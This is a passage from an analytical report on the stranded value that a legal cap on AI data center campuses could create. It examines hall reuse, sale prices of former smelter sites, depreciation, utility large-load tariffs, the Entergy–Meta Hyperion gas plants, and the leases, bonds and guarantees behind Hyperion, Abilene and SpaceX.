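Density makes these halls harder to re-let than liquid cooling does. A building with 100 megawatts of IT power holds about 700 racks of 142 kilowatts each. If ordinary racks of 5 to 10 kilowatts replaced them one for one, they would use between 3.5 and 7 megawatts, leaving at least 93 megawatts of cooling and electrical capacity unused. Epoch AI uses an industry estimate that liquid cooling adds only 7 to 10 percent to construction costs, so a tenant who didn't need it would leave only a small part of the owner's investment unused.

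The way rent is set makes this worse for the owner. Manzi, Georges and colleagues at S&P Global, a financial data and credit ratings company, note that data center contracts increasingly set the price by power, not floor space. A full hall of ordinary servers could therefore bring in less than a tenth of the former rent. The owner could fit in more racks by narrowing the aisles, but would soon need more air cooling. The hall already has some. Farney of the property firm JLL, quoted in RCR Wireless' *JLL*, says staff and network equipment still need air cooling in liquid-cooled halls.

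Supercomputers could use the full density, as could AI chips doing permitted work such as running finished models. Location could still be a problem, because Manzi and colleagues expect some of that work to need sites near cities, while developers have put many of the largest campuses in remote places with cheap land and power. Manzi and colleagues have seen industrial buildings and even offices become data centers, but few data centers become anything else. They expect remoteness to keep residual values low.

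Kroll's appraisers have a related difficulty pricing such halls. Rents for gigawatt sites are mostly confidential, so an appraiser may have to extrapolate from the rent on 10 megawatts in a major market to 1,000 megawatts far from any city. Large tenants usually pay less per kilowatt, and buyers may refuse to pay full price for features they do not need. Few whole sites are sold, either. Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report 2026* (2026) describes the market for single data centers as illiquid, although it expects more sales.

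Experience with older data centers suggests that refitting is difficult. Bisnow, a property news outlet, reports that owners rarely convert them for AI, even where large technology companies want to be. AI racks need new electrical, mechanical and cooling systems and stronger structures. In many older halls, the cables and power equipment cannot connect to the latest machines, so the owner has to redesign the whole electrical system. Farney says, however, that liquid cooling can work with existing chillers. An owner may then keep some of the most expensive outdoor equipment while replacing what is inside.

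Today's AI halls could run into the same problem. Foxconn's figure of up to 3,557 Vera Rubin racks per gigawatt implies 230 to 280 kilowatts per rack, up to twice the 142 kilowatts of the previous generation. The electrical standard may also change. Newkirk and colleagues model both a conventional data center, which delivers 480 volts of alternating current to its halls, and a newer design that delivers direct current at plus and minus 400 volts, in line with an emerging industry standard. If chip makers adopt direct current widely, a hall built in 2025 could need new power distribution long before its transformers wear out.

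Halls can also stand empty when nothing is wrong with them. After the dot-com boom, vacancy reached 50 to 70 percent in Northern Virginia, Dallas and Silicon Valley, and data center values crashed, even though these places were well connected and had many possible tenants. A slump in demand caused that crash, and a cap imposed during a shortage of computing could have a much milder effect. But the crash is a reason not to assume that an empty hall can always be let at the old rent.

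### What buyers have paid for powered sites

The prices of closed aluminium smelters are the clearest evidence of what a site with a large power supply and no useful buildings is worth. Smelters need a steady supply of hundreds of megawatts, and the grid connection often remains after the business closes.

Century Aluminum stopped production at its smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, in August 2022. In February 2026 it sold the site to an affiliate of TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that is moving into AI data centers, for $200 million in cash and a 6.8 percent stake in the planned development. Century recorded a gain of $287.9 million on net assets with a book value of $8.8 million, so it must have valued the whole payment at about $297 million. The land, buildings and equipment had a book value of $13.5 million.

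The Energy Mag's *Terawulf Adds 1.5 GW to AI Power Portfolio* (2026) gives the site's existing power as about 480 megawatts. The price was therefore about $420,000 per megawatt in cash, or $620,000 including the stake. Century can also require its partner to buy the stake for $300 million, starting a year after the data center begins delivering at least 375 megawatts to customers. That would raise the price to just over $1 million per megawatt, but only if the new campus is built and has customers for that much power.

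| Former smelter | When it stopped | Price | What the price implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville, Kentucky | 2022 | $200 million in cash, about $297 million with the stake | $420,000 to $620,000 per megawatt |
| Massena East, New York | 2014 | Up to $315 million for parts of the site | Depends on how much power the buyers get |
| Eastalco, Maryland | 2010 | $100 million for 2,100 acres | About $48,000 per acre |

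In October, *Alcoa Gains 8%, United States Antimony Jumps 10% After Alcoa's Q3 Beat* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Alcoa had agreed to sell parts of its Massena East smelter site. The last production lines there had closed 12 years earlier. Aluminum Market Update had singled out the transmission connection as a potential asset for redevelopment. In April, Alcoa was in advanced talks over the site with NYDIG, a bitcoin mining firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026).

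Alcoa had removed the old facilities at Eastalco and cleaned up the land before the sale, according to Pennsylvania Business Report. Hawesville has more than 250 buildable acres, so its cash price works out at up to $800,000 per buildable acre, about 17 times the Eastalco price per acre. Power probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it, because the Eastalco figure covers the whole property and that sale took place in a cooler market.

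Offices and bitcoin mines fit the same pattern. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises in *Adaptive Reuse of Vacant Real Estate for Data Centers* (2025) that securing power for an empty office building can raise its value before any tenant signs. The bitcoin miner TeraWulf earned $21 million of its $34 million revenue in the first quarter of 2026 from AI and other high-performance computing, according to Traders Union's *TeraWulf acquires Kentucky site to expand AI, HPC data center capacity*. This is good evidence that a miner can find AI customers, but it doesn't show that AI racks can go into old mining sheds.

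These sales support the claim that a powered site keeps value when its buildings do not. The site is worth far more than a derelict smelter's book value suggests, but that value is small compared with the cost of a new campus. Even at $620,000 per megawatt, Hawesville sold for about 6 percent of the construction cost in Epoch AI's model, which is roughly $10 million per megawatt of facility power.

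The sale prices may also come from the better sites. Ritenbaugh reports in *Alcoa courts data center industry* that Alcoa had put ten closed or curtailed sites up for sale, and a site that finds no buyer has no sale price. Waiting reduces the value further. At a 7 percent discount rate, $315 million received 12 years after a closure is worth $140 million on the day of closure.

A ready grid connection may justify a higher price because it lets a buyer earn income from its chips years sooner. Newkirk and colleagues find that a new connection can take more than five years in some regions. But a buyer can also avoid the queue by generating its own electricity. The same researchers cite an estimate that a solar and battery system for a data center takes two years to permit and build. When they include the value of computing lost to delay, a version of that system is the cheapest option they model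 in 85 percent of US locations, or 55 percent if gas plants become quicker to build. Where such a system is practical, a ready connection saves a buyer about two years rather than five.

A cap could remove the demand behind these prices, because all three smelter buyers wanted the land for data centers. If the law forbids more computing at a capped campus, the owner has to sell its spare power to some other industry, which may be difficult. The Hawesville smelter stood idle for three and a half years with its power supply in place until a data center developer bought it.

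### When the facility becomes worth more than the chips

At the start, a one-gigawatt campus has $26 billion of computing equipment and $12 billion of facility. Suppose the owner depreciates the first in equal steps over five years and the second over 20. After *t* years, the two book values are equal when:

26 × (1 − t/5) = 12 × (1 − t/20)

The equipment loses $5.2 billion in value a year and the facility loses $0.6 billion, so the initial $14 billion gap between them shrinks by $4.6 billion a year and closes after 3.04 years.

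| Years after opening | Computing equipment (billions) | Facility (billions) | Facility's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $26.0 | $12.0 | 32 percent |
| 1 | $20.8 | $11.4 | 35 percent |
| 2 | $15.6 | $10.8 | 41 percent |
| 3 | $10.4 | $10.2 | 50 percent |
| 4 | $5.2 | $9.6 | 65 percent |
| 5 | $0 | $9.0 | 100 percent |

The result depends much more on the life of the chips than on the life of the buildings. A six-year schedule for the equipment delays the crossover to 3.75 years, and a 35 percent annual fall in value brings it forward to just over two. Changing the facility's life to 30 years moves it by less than two months. (The calculation depreciates land along with everything else, which makes little difference because land is such a small part of the cost.)

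If the owner replaces the chips at the end of year five, spending another $26 billion on equipment, the equipment's book value will again exceed the facility's, which will have fallen to $9 billion. Because this gap is wider than the one at the start, the facility's book value will not exceed the equipment's again until 3.7 years after the replacement. After a second replacement in year ten, this will take 4.3 years. After a third in year 15, both book values will reach zero together in year 20.

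Owners are likely to replace chips in batches rather than all at once. An owner that replaced a fifth of its chips every year would always have between $10.4 billion and $15.6 billion of equipment on its books, which from year five onwards is more than the facility is worth. If an owner replaced most of its chips at once, a cap just before the replacement would put mostly buildings and old chips at risk, and the owner could cancel the new order if its contract allowed. The same cap a few months later would put up to $26 billion of new equipment at risk.

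Book value can understate what the halls would be worth without the cap. Manzi and colleagues cite a record-low capitalization rate (a property's yearly income divided by its price) of 4.4 percent for data centers. At that rate, a hall earning $100 million a year would sell for about $2.3 billion, whatever it cost to build. An estimator who has a signed lease should use the lease income instead of the depreciation schedule.

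### Usable halls and dark halls

Whether the owner can reuse spare halls depends on what the cap limits. The owner could fill them with ordinary servers under a cap on the number of AI chips or on AI computing capacity, but a cap on the power of the whole site would leave them unused, because any tenant's machines would count towards it.

Half of the facility at the model campus cost $6 billion. Two years after opening, that half has a book value of $5.4 billion, which this example uses as an estimate of its value without the cap. The salvage values below are what the owner could get by selling the halls or their contents, after removal costs.

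| Spare halls under the cap | Low salvage value | High salvage value |
|---|---|---|
| Usable for other computing | $1.0 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Dark | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion |

For usable halls, the high figure assumes permitted users with dense racks fill all of them after a year. Epoch AI puts the yearly charge for a facility at 13 percent of its cost, so the empty year costs about $0.8 billion. The low figure assumes the halls attract only ordinary servers, with two 10-kilowatt racks replacing each AI rack. These would use 14 percent of the power and support 14 percent of the value, or about $0.8 billion. Selling surplus equipment at the low prices used for dark halls would add nearly $0.3 billion.

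For dark halls, both cases value the shell at zero, and the resale prices are assumptions. In the high case, the owner recovers 70 percent of the purchase price of the generators, 50 percent for the other electrical equipment and 30 percent for the cooling, for a total of $1.2 billion. The site and its 600-megawatt connection sell for the full Hawesville price, which adds $0.4 billion. This requires a buyer who can legally use the power, perhaps because the law would treat the site as separate. In the low case, the three recovery rates are 30, 15 and 5 percent, and the connection is worth almost nothing. Prices could fall that low if many campuses sold chillers at once.

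Leaving the halls dark would therefore cost their owner between $3.8 billion and $5.0 billion. The chips from those halls would lose about $1.7 billion in value if they could all run at another site after six months. In that case, the facility would account for more than two thirds of the total loss, although it made up less than a third of the original cost.

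## Working out the power commitments

A campus's electricity contracts remain in force even if half of the campus is switched off. The owner may have promised to pay for a gigawatt for 12 or 20 years, and a utility may have built power plants because of that promise. An estimate must therefore include the payments still due for power the campus can no longer use, minus what another buyer would pay for that power.

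The amount depends on how the campus gets its electricity. It may buy from a utility on standard terms, contract with a particular power plant, rely on plants that a utility builds for it, or run its own generators. A large campus may combine several of these.

### Utility tariffs for large loads

A large-load tariff sets standard terms for a utility's very big customers and needs a state regulator's approval. It is meant to keep other customers from paying for lines and power plants if a big customer leaves. Ohio's regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered AEP Ohio in July 2025 to write such a tariff for data centers. In February 2025, Indiana Michigan Power (2025) announced its regulator's order on a settlement with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The table gives the main terms as described by the law firm Vorys, the trade publication Utility Dive, Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana ratepayer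 advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company* and, for Consumers Energy in Michigan, the National Law Review.

| | AEP Ohio | Indiana Michigan Power | Consumers Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract length | At least 8 years, after a build-up of up to 4 | At least 12 years, after a build-up of up to 5 | At least 15 years |
| Minimum charge | Up to 85 percent of contracted capacity | About $332 million a year for 1,000 MW | 80 percent of contracted capacity |
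| Collateral | Higher for customers without strong credit ratings and ample cash | 24 times the highest expected monthly bill, excluding fuel | Half of the exit fee |
| Leaving early | Exit fee of three years' minimum charges | A 20 percent cut is free after year five, with 42 months' notice; larger cuts incur a fee | Exit fee |

An Ohio customer with a 1,000-megawatt contract that halved its use would still pay for 850 megawatts, so its charge would fall by at most 15 percent. According to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*, a customer can leave only after eight years, and must then either pay an exit fee or give three years' notice. In April 2026 the regulator also let AEP Ohio add a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers, as WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026) reported.

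AEP Ohio's minimum mainly pays for the wires, because customers there buy the electricity itself from competing suppliers. A campus in Ohio may therefore also have a long commitment to its electricity supplier. Indiana Michigan Power also owns power plants, and its minimum has to help pay for them.

The terms in force today may not apply to a campus already running. JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge* notes that existing data centers, and expansions of less than 25 megawatts, are exempt from most of the Ohio tariff. The Indiana tariff covers new or expanded sites of at least 70 megawatts, or 150 megawatts across one company's sites. An estimator should start with the date and terms of the campus's own contract.

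### What a 500-megawatt cut would cost in Indiana

Ben Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group that signed the Indiana settlement, estimated that a 1,000-megawatt data center would normally pay $492 million a year for power. Under the new terms it would owe at least $332 million no matter how little it used, compared with $173 million under the old terms.

Suppose a cap takes effect at the end of the fifth contract year, with seven years left, and the customer has to cut 500 megawatts. The customer gives notice that day to reduce its contract by the permitted 20 percent. The reduction starts three and a half years later, or slightly later if the customer has to wait for the regional market's new delivery year.

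At the normal price, 500 megawatts would cost $246 million a year. The customer owes at least the $332 million minimum, so it pays at least $86 million a year for power it does not use. It could pay more if the minimum covers only fixed charges and the electricity it uses is billed separately. Adding half of the remaining $160 million of the full-contract bill gives an upper limit of $412 million, of which $166 million is for unused power. The table assumes that the minimum falls in proportion to the contract.

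| | First 3.5 years | Last 3.5 years | Seven-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted capacity | 1,000 MW | 800 MW | |
| Minimum bill per year | $332 million | $266 million | $2.09 billion |
| Normal price of 500 MW per year | $246 million | $246 million | $1.72 billion |
| Paid for unused power per year, low | $86 million | $20 million | $370 million |
| Paid for unused power per year, high | $166 million | $100 million | $930 million |

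Discounted at 7 percent, the seven-year totals are worth about $305 million and $735 million on the day of the cap. If the customer could instead leave by paying an exit fee on Ohio's formula, the fee would be three years' minimum charges on 500 megawatts, or $498 million. Paying it would make sense only if staying would cost more than that. Indiana's fee may differ, and Power Technology reports that the regulator changed the settlement's terms for cuts above 20 percent, so an actual estimate should use the formula in the regulator's order.

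The amount recovered if the customer goes bankrupt depends on the collateral. If the $332 million annual minimum excludes fuel, collateral equal to 24 months of it would be $664 million, enough to cover the lower estimate and most of the higher one.

### Contracts with a power plant

A company can also sign a long-term purchase contract with the owner of a power plant. Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the buyer pays for a minimum quantity whether or not it uses the power. If the buyer may resell what it does not need, its yearly loss is:

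Loss = unused electricity × (contract price − resale price)

The payments still due under a power contract are a poor measure of the loss when the buyer can resell the power. A steady 500 megawatts comes to 4.38 million megawatt-hours a year, which costs about $350 million at a contract price of $80 per megawatt-hour. A buyer that resells the power at $60 loses about $88 million a year, while one that resells it at $95 gains about $66 million.

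Some companies use their own supply contracts to help a utility serve their data centers. An April order by the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) describes an agreement under which Google will transfer generating capacity to Indiana Michigan Power, the utility that supplies Google's Fort Wayne site. If a cap shrank that site, the capacity would still have value in the regional market, but Google could withdraw it only if the agreement allowed that.

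### The Louisiana gas plants

Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest electric utility, is building gas plants to serve Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish. A tariff spreads the risk of one customer leaving across a utility's existing system, but Entergy is building most of the supply for a single customer, and the plants should outlast Meta's contracts.

Entergy applied in October 2024 to build three plants of 754 megawatts each. The Louisiana Public Service Commission approved them in August 2025 by four votes to one (*Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session*, 2025). The commissioner who proposed approval called the campus a chance to bring jobs to one of the state's poorest regions, and said the conditions would reduce the risk to other customers.

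In March 2026 Entergy and Meta agreed on seven more plants. *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026) put the cost of all ten at nearly $11 billion. By August the estimate for the seven new plants alone was $12.9 billion, according to *Data centers’ AI boom spurs new natural gas power plans* (Singerman, 2026). Most of the other details of the second deal come from *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks* (Arbaje, 2026). Arbaje works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the plan before the commission.

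| | First three plants | Seven more plants |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Approved and under construction | Vote due on 16 December |
| Capacity | 2,262 MW | 5,278 MW |
| Estimated cost | $3.2 billion at first; the whole approved project rose from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion in May 2026 | $12.9 billion, within a project of more than $15 billion |
| Meta's contract | 15 years | 20 years |
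| Life of the plants | Often more than 30 or 40 years | Entergy would depreciate four over 20 years and three over 32 |

The $3.2 billion figure and the lifespans for the first deal come from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Wants to Fast-Track Gas Plants for Meta Data Center*. If Entergy depreciated the $4.4 billion project evenly over 30 years, $2.2 billion would remain undepreciated when Meta's 15-year contract ended. Over 40 years, $2.75 billion would remain.

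For the second deal, Entergy expects to have depreciated about 75 percent of the cost of the plants and batteries by the end of the contract. Arbaje calculates that the remaining cost would be about $3.4 billion. Even the plants depreciated over 20 years would have some cost left, because the contract would start in 2028, before Entergy had finished building them all.

A cap could come much earlier. If it took effect five years after all seven plants opened, about $10.2 billion of their cost would still be undepreciated on a straight-line basis. Meta's remaining payments would cover most of that if the contract held.

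### Who pays if the load disappears

Entergy argues that its other customers would be better off. According to Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026), the two deals would bring them about $2.65 billion in benefits, and Meta would pay its full cost of service. Rachel Peterson, Meta's vice president for data centers, said the company had worked with Entergy to ensure that other consumers would not pay its costs. In The Hayride's *Louisiana regulators approve infrastructure upgrades to handle Meta data center*, Entergy executive Larry Hand called the first deal as close as regulation gets to "a no-regrets type of deal". He doubted that Meta would spend more than $10 billion and walk away after 15 years.

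Meta would pay a minimum charge covering the annual capital cost of the new plants, the return to Entergy's investors, fixed operating costs, taxes and insurance. It is also paying for $1.2 billion of substations and transmission upgrades under the first deal. Other customers must pay at least $470 million for a new transmission line, according to BIZ Magazine. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the cost of that line at $550 million.

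The critics' main objection is that if Meta ended the second contract early, Entergy could ask to keep the plants as "retained generators" and charge its other customers for the remaining cost. Entergy would have a reason to do this, because it would earn a return of about 9.7 percent on the plants while it kept them. Consultants for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, testified that customers would then appear to bear all the financial risk. The groups' lawyers at Earthjustice add that Meta's separate lease on the campus lets it leave after four years.

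Keeping the plants would not necessarily be a bad deal for those customers, since they might need the power. Their loss would be the unpaid cost minus what the plants were worth to them. If $10.2 billion were unpaid and the plants were worth $7 billion, customers would lose $3.2 billion. The 2025 settlement favours this outcome for the first three plants. It treats them as resources for all customers and entitles Entergy to a reasonable chance to recover prudently incurred construction costs (Entergy Louisiana, *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57*, 2025).

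Entergy's forecast also leaves little room for error. For the second deal, it expects a benefit to other customers of $1.9 billion over 20 years if Meta renews and $991 million if it does not. Total costs would be $28.5 billion, so a 3.5 percent increase would eliminate the smaller benefit. Arbaje notes that the cost of the first project has already risen by about 12 percent. That comparison probably overstates the risk, because Meta's minimum charge includes capital costs and may rise with them.

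Fuel and maintenance costs expose other customers more directly. Entergy would recover them through a charge on every customer's electricity use, and Meta's minimum payment does not include that charge. Major maintenance alone would cost about $10.3 million a year per plant, or $72 million for all seven, and Entergy would also pay fixed fees to reserve space on gas pipelines. If a cap halved Hyperion's electricity use, Meta's share of these costs would shrink and other customers would pay more, even if Meta honoured its contract in full.

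Outsiders cannot easily test either side's figures. Meta is not a party to the second case, and in August 2026 the commission voted 3–1 against requiring Meta to hand over evidence on its power demand and jobs (McEwen 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). In February the commission had declined to act on the advocates' request to investigate Meta's new financing. Opponents have asked a judge to stop the December vote (Hawkins 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

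A cap set before Entergy builds the seven plants would avoid most of their cost. Once the plants were running, a one-gigawatt cap would be very expensive, because Meta wants Hyperion's computing to draw about five gigawatts at its peak.

### Turbines on the site

An owner that generates its own power bears the loss on the generators directly, but can recover some of it by selling them. SpaceX plans to buy $2.8 billion of gas turbines for its AI sites over three years, including $2 billion of mobile ones, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. If SpaceX can still cancel an order, it loses only the deposit or cancellation fee.

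These turbines could lose value even without a cap. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued over nearly 30 turbines that xAI ran without permits near Memphis, and SpaceX's prospectus warns that injunctions or revoked permits could hurt its AI business. If a court would have stopped some of the turbines anyway, an estimator should not attribute all of their lost value to the cap.

Used turbine prices have no public index like those for GPU rents, so an estimator needs quotes from dealers. The cost of new plants gives some idea of demand. Entergy's first estimate for its three approved plants works out at about $1,400 per kilowatt, and its estimate for the next seven at about $2,450. Differences between the sites may explain part of the increase, but the increase suggests that buyers would pay well for working turbines available immediately.

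Mobile turbines should keep more of their value than fixed ones because a buyer can move them without dismantling a power station. If SpaceX had bought all $2.8 billion of turbines and recovered 80 percent of what it paid for the mobile ones and 50 percent for the rest, it would get back $2.0 billion. At 40 and 20 percent, it would get back just under $1.0 billion. All four rates are assumptions. Factories, oil fields and utilities also use turbines, so a cap on AI campuses would probably depress turbine prices less than chip prices.

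### Whether a cap would excuse payment

A customer legally required to cut its power use might argue that a force majeure or change-of-law clause releases it from the minimum charge. A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. A change-of-law clause determines who bears the cost of new legislation, and may let the parties renegotiate or end the contract.

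A force majeure defense looks weak against most minimum charges. A cap would stop the customer from using power but not from paying for it, and force majeure clauses commonly do not excuse payment. Minimum charges also exist to cover cases where a customer uses less power than it planned. The customer would have a better argument if the cap prohibited the utility from delivering the power, because the utility could not then perform its side of the contract. A legislature could settle the matter by stating in the cap whether existing contracts survive.

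The contract's wording matters, but outsiders often cannot see it. Meta's service agreement with Entergy is not public. The parties to the 2025 settlement filed some material under seal, and the settlement states that approving the plants does not approve the agreement or its terms. Entergy also signs individual agreements with large customers in Mississippi. Synapse Energy Economics' *In the Dark* recommends standard contract lengths, minimum charges, exit fees and collateral there. An estimator who cannot see the contract should calculate the loss both ways.

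Excusing the customer would change who pays without reducing the total. In the Indiana example, the utility would lose the $370 million to $930 million instead, and would probably ask the regulator to let it charge other customers. Collateral might not help, because a utility generally cannot draw on it for a debt the customer does not owe.

### What the freed power is worth

Where electricity is scarce, another customer may want the power a capped campus gives up. AEP Ohio had 30,000 megawatts of proposed projects waiting to connect when it asked for its new tariff, according to News From The States. Developers would probably never have built some of these projects, but even a small fraction of the total could use 500 megawatts. Indiana Michigan Power expects its peak load in Indiana to rise from 2,800 megawatts to more than 7,000 by 2030.

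One rough price comes from the payment an Indiana utility makes to customers who let it interrupt their supply. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Utility Articles Order 4.8.26* (2026) sets this payment at $8.50 per kilowatt per month, based partly on recent auction prices for generating capacity. For 500 megawatts, that is $51 million a year, or $357 million over seven years. The seven-year total would offset nearly all of the low estimate in the worked example and a little over a third of the high one.

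The customer would receive this value only if its contract let it transfer the capacity or gave it credit when the utility found a replacement customer. Otherwise the utility could collect the minimum charge, sell the same capacity again, and keep the extra income unless the regulator passed it on to other customers. Society's loss is smaller in every case because someone uses the power.

Critics of the Louisiana plants mostly worry about a collapse in demand for AI. IEEFA, a research institute that opposes much new gas investment, warns in *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) that customers would be liable for stranded costs if demand fell short of Meta's expectations. In that case, few other data centers would want the power. A limit on the size of each site, by contrast, would leave demand for computing intact, and some of the work might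 move to smaller sites served by the same utility.

Entergy might find other uses for three surplus plants, such as replacing older ones. All ten plants would add more than 30 percent to Louisiana's generating capacity, and finding other customers for that much power would probably take years.

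## Following the debt, leases and guarantees

Two campuses could lose the same amount under a cap, but the loss might fall on a technology company's shareholders at one and on a pension fund that bought bonds at the other. To find out who bears the loss, an estimator has to trace payments from the customer to the tenant, then to the landlord and its lenders.

The lease is usually the most important of these contracts. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing from a law firm that worked on the Hyperion financing, explains that lenders base the size of a loan on the rent a tenant has promised. Leases commonly run for 15 years, and lenders want the rent from those years to repay most or all of the debt. They resist any clause that lets the tenant leave early or give up part of its space or power.

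The effect of a cap on rent would depend partly on the lease's clauses on lost power. If the grid cuts supply, a Clifford Chance briefing recommends that rent fall in proportion to the lost power, up to a limit, and that the tenant have no right to terminate. In a stricter version, the tenant pays full rent and gets its credit only from money left over after the debt payment. A clause written for grid shortages may not mention a legal limit on the size of the site, so the parties could dispute whether it applies to a cap. A tenant might also try to terminate by claiming prolonged force majeure, although the briefing advises landlords to restrict that right to the affected part of a campus.

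If the rent does not cover the debt, the landlord normally bears the first losses, up to the amount of its own investment. A guarantee may cover some or all of the rest, and the lenders bear any remainder.

### Hyperion: short leases and a guarantee

Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and Meta owns 20 percent. Meta (2025) put the development cost at about $27 billion for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network connections. That excludes chips, so Meta presumably buys those itself. At the model campus's $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, filling two gigawatts would cost roughly $45 billion to $54 billion, depending on whether the two gigawatts are facility power or IT power. Meta would directly bear any loss on the chips.

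In October 2025, a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet issued $27.3 billion of bonds, due in 2049, to pay for the rest. In *Data Centers*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the debt at 90 percent of the $30.4 billion in assets. He calculates that the bonds cost 1.2 percentage points a year more than Meta's ordinary borrowing, which adds $5.7 billion in interest that Meta pays through its rent. The bondholders have no general claim on Meta, so they depend on its contractual promises to the venture.

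Meta has arranged five four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049, and can give up all or part of the campus at each renewal. Bisnow notes that leases at this scale typically last at least ten years. To compensate for the short term, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee, a tenant's promise to pay, up to a limit, if the property is worth less than an agreed floor when the lease ends. If Meta leaves, the venture puts the property up for sale, and Meta owes:

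Guarantee payment = the larger of zero and (guaranteed minimum value − sale price)

According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the guaranteed values are high enough to repay the bonds. Meta's announcement describes a "capped cash payment" that is due only under certain conditions and during the first 16 years of operations. The last renewal before the bonds mature comes at the end of year 16, so the guarantee seems to cover every date on which Meta could leave early.

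### Who would absorb a $15 billion loss

Suppose Hyperion is complete, with $30 billion of assets and $27 billion of debt. A facility cap of one gigawatt halves the campus's value, Meta declines to renew its lease, and the campus sells for $15 billion. The table divides the $15 billion loss under three assumptions about the guarantee. The $8 billion limit in the last column is invented.

| Who bears the loss | No guarantee | Guarantee covers all the debt | Guarantee limited to $8 billion |
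|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl's funds, as owners | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Meta, as part owner | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Meta, as guarantor | $0 | $12.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Bondholders | $12.0 billion | $0 | $4.0 billion |

With a full guarantee, Meta bears 84 percent of the loss on a campus it owns 20 percent of. If the guarantee failed, perhaps because a condition was not met, the bondholders would bear 80 percent of the loss.

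Until the first renewal date, who bears the loss depends on whether Meta still owes full rent. Repaying $27.3 billion in equal yearly instalments from 2029 to 2049, at the bonds' 6.58 percent interest, would take about $2.5 billion a year. Schmedders cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the venture will have $1.12 of cash for every dollar due, which implies about $2.8 billion a year from Meta after the venture's costs. If Meta owed full rent but could not use half of the campus, it would pay $1.4 billion a year for the unusable space, and the bondholders would still receive every payment. If the rent fell by 11 percent, the margin would be used up, and if it fell by half, Beignet would have 56 cents for each dollar due.

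The guarantee becomes less important as Beignet repays the debt. On the same instalment schedule, Beignet would still owe about $24 billion at the first renewal in 2033, $20 billion in 2037, $15 billion in 2041 and $8.5 billion in 2045. If the campus were worth $15 billion, Meta would have to pay about $9 billion in 2033 but almost nothing in 2041. The actual repayment schedule may differ.

A guarantee payment is also a poor measure of stranded value, because it covers a fall in price whatever the cause. If the campus would have sold for $20 billion in 2033 without the cap, Meta would still have owed $4 billion on leaving that year. The cap would then account for only $5 billion of the $9 billion payment.

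None of these protections has started yet, because Hyperion is still under construction. The leases begin when the buildings are finished, and the guarantee covers only years of operation. Until then, Meta, as the developer, bears the risk of delays and cost overruns. Public accounts of the deal do not make clear whether Meta is also responsible if a law forbids the campus as designed. Beignet sold the bonds privately and does not have to file annual financial reports with the US securities regulator, so outsiders may not learn who is responsible until a payment is due.

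Meta's balance sheet is little help in finding these obligations. American accounting rules require a company to record a later lease only if renewal is reasonably certain, and this kind of guarantee only if payment is probable. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that Meta records neither, even though it will have to either renew or face the guarantee. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece in a bond-market magazine, reports that Meta's auditor approved keeping the venture's debt off the balance sheet but flagged the decision as a critical audit matter, one that required especially difficult judgement. According to IFR, S&P gave the guarantee no value when it assessed Meta's debts, while Moody's took a different view. An estimator should therefore look for guarantees in the notes to a tenant's accounts.

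### Abilene: a lease that outlasts the chips

At Abilene, OpenAI's payments for computing help Oracle pay its rent, and that rent helps the developer repay its loans. According to news reports, banks lent much of the construction money, and Oracle leased the campus for 15 years.

If a cap shut down half of the halls, OpenAI would lose computing capacity. Its contract with Oracle, which is not public, would determine whether it could also pay less. Oracle would probably have a harder time reducing its own costs. Quirke (2026), in *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*, points out that Oracle has made long-term commitments on buildings and equipment for OpenAI and would owe the full amount even if OpenAI's payments slowed.

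The length of the lease adds to Oracle's risk. Chips that last five or six years would need replacing at least twice during a 15-year lease. If a cap prevented Oracle from refilling a hall, it could keep paying rent for years after the original chips had stopped earning money. Oracle would therefore lose money on both the chips it owns and the halls it rents.

The banks' position depends on when the cap arrives. Construction lenders commonly expect a bond issue to repay them once tenants occupy the halls, and Clifford Chance explains that the rent determines how much those bonds can raise. If a cap came before the bond issue and halved the rent, the bonds might raise only about half as much. The developer would then have to invest more of its own money, or the banks would have to extend their loans. If Oracle still owed full rent, the bonds could raise nearly as much as before, provided investors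 trusted Oracle to pay.

Investors already have doubts about that. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) reports that an $18 billion loan for another Oracle site, in New Mexico, recently traded at about 90 cents on the dollar. Dubitsky has argued for a year that Oracle's ratings are too high, and a single quoted price may not represent the whole loan. If that price did apply to the whole loan, the lenders' claims would have lost about $1.8 billion in market value, even with no cap in place.

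### SpaceX: a three-year contract with 90 days' notice

SpaceX runs the Colossus sites itself, so it has no separate landlord like Hyperion's to share the loss. Some lenders do have an interest in its chips, through the $9.0 billion of debt it took on by selling AI equipment and leasing it back. SpaceX would probably still owe the lease payments if the chips sat idle, since such contracts normally require payment whether or not the equipment is running.

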